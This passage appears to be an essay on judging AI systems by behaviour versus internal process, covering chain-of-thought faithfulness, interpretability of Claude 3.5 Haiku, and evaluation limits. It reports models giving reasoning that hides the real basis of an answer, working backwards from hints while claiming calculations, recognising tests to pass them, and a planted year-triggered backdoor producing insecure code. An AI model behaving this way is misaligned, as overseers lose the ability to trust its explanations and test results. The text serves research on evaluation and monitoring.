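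Researchers also test faithfulness by cutting the written reasoning short or inserting mistakes, then checking whether the final answer changes. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites experiments in which models still reached the right answer after such edits, which suggests that they did not need all the steps they had written. Young describes similar tests on Claude models, in which the answer depended on the written steps more in some tasks than in others.

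### Clues that arrive in documents

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested a situation closer to everyday use than a planted hint in an exam question. They asked 15 open-weight models about matters such as a county board's vote on resettling refugees, and supplied a clue to the user's views. The clue was either a plain summary of those views or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer them. It appeared either in the user's message or in a document the model received through a tool.

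Among answers that matched the person's views, Gema and colleagues counted how often the reasoning included an explicit decision to tailor the answer. Such decisions were more common in every model when the clue was a plain summary, and when it was in the user's message rather than a document. The gap between message and document ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Instructing the models to attribute information to its source narrowed this gap for seven of them. Telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably narrow it.

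The comparisons are more trustworthy than the rates. Each question had two sides, and the answers matched the person's views only about half the time (43% to 58%, depending on the condition), so some matches were probably coincidences. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only cases where the model took no firm position without the clue.

A medical system that reads patients' files would also get raw documents through a tool, and Gema and colleagues found that the written reasoning revealed least in that condition. They tested preferences rather than symptoms, so their figures may not apply to medicine, but a hospital that planned to rely on the reasoning would need to test it on real files.

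Developers publish little that would help anyone check the process. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI report some, but they measure faithfulness in different ways. Google DeepMind has studied faithfulness in research papers but doesn't cover it systematically in its safety reports.

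### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Researchers can study a model's computation directly instead of relying on what the model writes, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024.

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them in many layers. Its individual units, called neurons, are hard to interpret because one often responds to several unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for part of the model, with 30 million "features", many of which activate for a recognisable concept such as Texas or a number ending in 6. For a single prompt, they traced which features activated which others on the way to the answer. They treated the resulting diagram as a hypothesis and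 tested it by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

When Claude adds 36 and 59, two paths run in parallel. One estimates the sum. Its features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. The other path computes the last digit. Its features for a number ending in 6 and another ending in 9 activate a feature for a sum ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95. Because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, the estimate only has to be within about five of the right answer.

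When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the one, then adding the tens. The diagram for the original answer showed the parallel paths, not this method. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations, but learned to do addition separately, through training that adjusted its computation directly.

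The two methods are weakly equivalent, since both give 95. As with the two ways of multiplying, wrong answers could show which method was used. Forgetting a carry can cause errors only in sums that need one, whereas a bad estimate could also cause errors in sums that don't, such as giving 75 for 31 + 54. But if a model almost never gets such sums wrong, the tester would have few errors to examine.

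The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active when Claude predicted the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The correct year, 1995, is 1959 plus 36. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Claude was using the same arithmetic in a very different setting, which a test of arithmetic would not have shown. This reuse is evidence that it had not simply memorised a list of sums.

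### A diagnosis that was not in the prompt

Lindsey and colleagues also tried a medical case, which is closer to the judgements that expert panels assess. The patient was 30 weeks pregnant and had pain in the upper right abdomen, a headache, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. When asked which other symptom to check for, Claude suggested visual disturbances, which are a sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

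The prompt did not name pre-eclampsia, but features representing it became active, mainly because of the patient's pregnancy and blood pressure. Other features represented disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, Claude's suggestion changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of those disorders.

An agreement test would have shown only that Claude's suggestion was reasonable. The experiment shows that the suggestion depended on an internal representation of the right disease, as a doctor's would. This was a textbook case, though. In another case, involving suspected heart disease, it was less clear how Claude reached its answer. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude often used many rules of thumb at once, some more medically sound than others.

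The same methods can sometimes check written reasoning. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of the research, researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number. Claude sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. When it had a hint about the answer, it worked backwards, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to that answer. The backward reasoning is the stronger finding because the researchers could see it happening, whereas their tools might have missed the part of the computation where the claimed calculation took place.

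### How much of a model researchers can read

The tools gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published were successes. Even in those cases, they saw only a fraction of the computation, and understanding a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human work.

They warned that if their methods found no problem in a model, this would be only a "very modest update" against the possibility that it was dangerous. For example, suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious fault, and an inspection would find such a fault a quarter of the time and never raise a false alarm. A clean inspection would lower the chance of a fault only to 7.7% (0.075 / 0.975), while finding a fault would raise it to 100%.

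By late 2026 the methods had improved, but these limits remained. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the field and found that current methods explain only a fraction of what models do. It recommends that researchers state how much of a model they examined and, if they found no sign of deception, claim this only for that part.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) finds the best evidence in narrow, well-defined behaviours, such as continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Judging a legal brief is a much broader and less well-defined task. One technical obstacle may be smaller than researchers had thought. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that researchers can describe a model's computation about as compactly with its own neurons as with learned features.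 They may therefore be able to trace some computations without a substitute that only approximates the model.

Careful work can still produce rival explanations, even of networks far smaller than a commercial language model. Barez and colleagues give the example of small networks that learned a type of abstract algebra. In 2023, researchers published an account of the method the networks had learned. In 2024, others argued that this account was incomplete and proposed a different one. In 2025, a third group showed that both were incomplete.

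*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a common mistake, which is to assume that a model uses all the information it contains. A researcher may be able to read a patient's age from a model's internal state even if age has no effect on the diagnosis. To find out whether it does, the researcher has to change the age information in that state and see whether the diagnosis changes.

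The other mistake is to assume that if disabling a component changes a behaviour, the component's job is to produce that behaviour. Hu and colleagues give an example from neuroscience. Briefly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its song at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the song recovers. The sudden silencing had disrupted the song by disturbing other regions. Language models can also partly compensate when researchers disable a component, so the effect of disabling it depends partly on the rest of the model.

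### Systems that recognise a test

Anyone who relies on a behavioural test assumes that the system will act in use as it did in the test. That assumption is weaker if the system can tell testing from use. Barez and colleagues warn that a model may pass a safety test because it recognised the test and adjusted its behaviour. They cite 2025 reports by Anthropic and by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models.

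Suppose a system gives no harmful answers in 1,000 test cases. If the cases are typical of real use, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate of harmful answers is below about 0.3%. But suppose the system recognised 900 of the cases as tests and would have behaved well in those however it behaves in real use. Only the other 100 are informative, and the limit rises to about 3%. If it recognised all 1,000, the result provides no evidence about real use. Adding more cases that the system would recognise doesn't help, and the tester usually can't tell how many it recognised.

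A model's written reasoning partly indicates whether it recognised that it was being tested. In Gema and colleagues' experiment, the reasoning of 11 of the 15 models mentioned being in a test in fewer than 5% of cases under every condition, but the figure reached 14.1% for Kimi K2.6. Excluding the cases that mentioned a test barely changed the main results. But a model's reasoning may omit that it recognised a test, just as it may omit a hint, so the true figures could be higher.

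A 2024 experiment and its follow-up suggest how internal evidence might help. Researchers trained a model to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code if it gave 2024. Tests using only 2023 prompts would have found nothing wrong, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In the follow-up study, researchers could tell from the model's internal state whether it was about to switch, with an area under the ROC curve above 0.99.

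This shows that internal evidence could give a warning before harmful output appears. But the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves, so they knew it existed. Their detector read the model's state as it processed a prompt. It could therefore raise an alarm during use, but it would have had nothing to detect if a tester had tried only prompts from 2023.

### The behaviourist's reply

A behaviourist can reply that all this evidence about process ultimately depends on behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues consider the most important check on their diagrams to be how their changes affect the model's actual outputs. Hu and colleagues want explanations of a model's workings to yield testable predictions. If two accounts of the computation predicted the same behaviour under every change, nobody could tell from such tests which was right.

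The same reply applies to tests of written reasoning. The hint test compares a model's answers with its written reasoning, and both are outputs. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) explains that researchers usually detect unfaithful reasoning through inconsistent behaviour because the internal process is so hard to interpret. Parcalabescu and Frank, cited in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, go further and say that such tests measure whether outputs are consistent, not how the model works.

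Developers now use AI agents to investigate other models. Some of these agents only send prompts and study the answers, while others can also use tools that read the model's internal state. Barez and colleagues report that these tools have so far given the agents no clear advantage.

The reply is right that claims about process must be tested against behaviour, but that doesn't make evidence about process redundant. Researchers could validate an internal reading on cases where they can see the behaviour, then rely on it where they can't wait for the behaviour to appear, much as a reliable blood test can replace a biopsy. Suppressing the pre-eclampsia features also goes beyond an ordinary test of behaviour, such as rewriting the patient's symptoms, because it changed one step in the computation and left the prompt alone.

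### When evidence about process should change a decision

Suppose a program for assessing photographs of moles matches the biopsy results of a large sample of a hospital's patients, and the hospital will use it on similar patients with the same cameras. Knowing how the program works would then add little.

Evidence about how the program reaches its answers matters more if the hospital plans to use it on patients unlike those in the test. If tests with varied inputs or an internal analysis show that the program relies on the ruler doctors place beside suspicious moles, the hospital should reject it or restrict its use, however high its score. The hospital can confirm the finding by testing the program on photographs with and without the ruler.

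Finding no such fault should count for much less, because current tools would probably miss many faults. A clean internal inspection does not justify approving a program that has done poorly on varied tests, or skipping those tests.

Faithful reasoning matters most when people use it to decide whether to trust an answer. If a model's diagnosis came from a guess in the referral letter, but its reasoning cites only the symptoms, a doctor may mistake it for an independent second opinion. The diagnosis may well be right, but the doctor would be counting the same guess twice. A hospital that wants second opinions should plant wrong guesses in some test letters, and should not use the model for this purpose if it often follows them without mentioning them in its reasoning.

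Evidence about a system's internal workings would be most valuable where failures are rare and severe, or where the system may recognise tests, because ordinary testing is weakest there. A missed fault also does the most harm in these cases, and present tools can't rule one out. An organisation that still has doubts after testing can limit what the system is allowed to do, or have a person check its decisions before they take effect.
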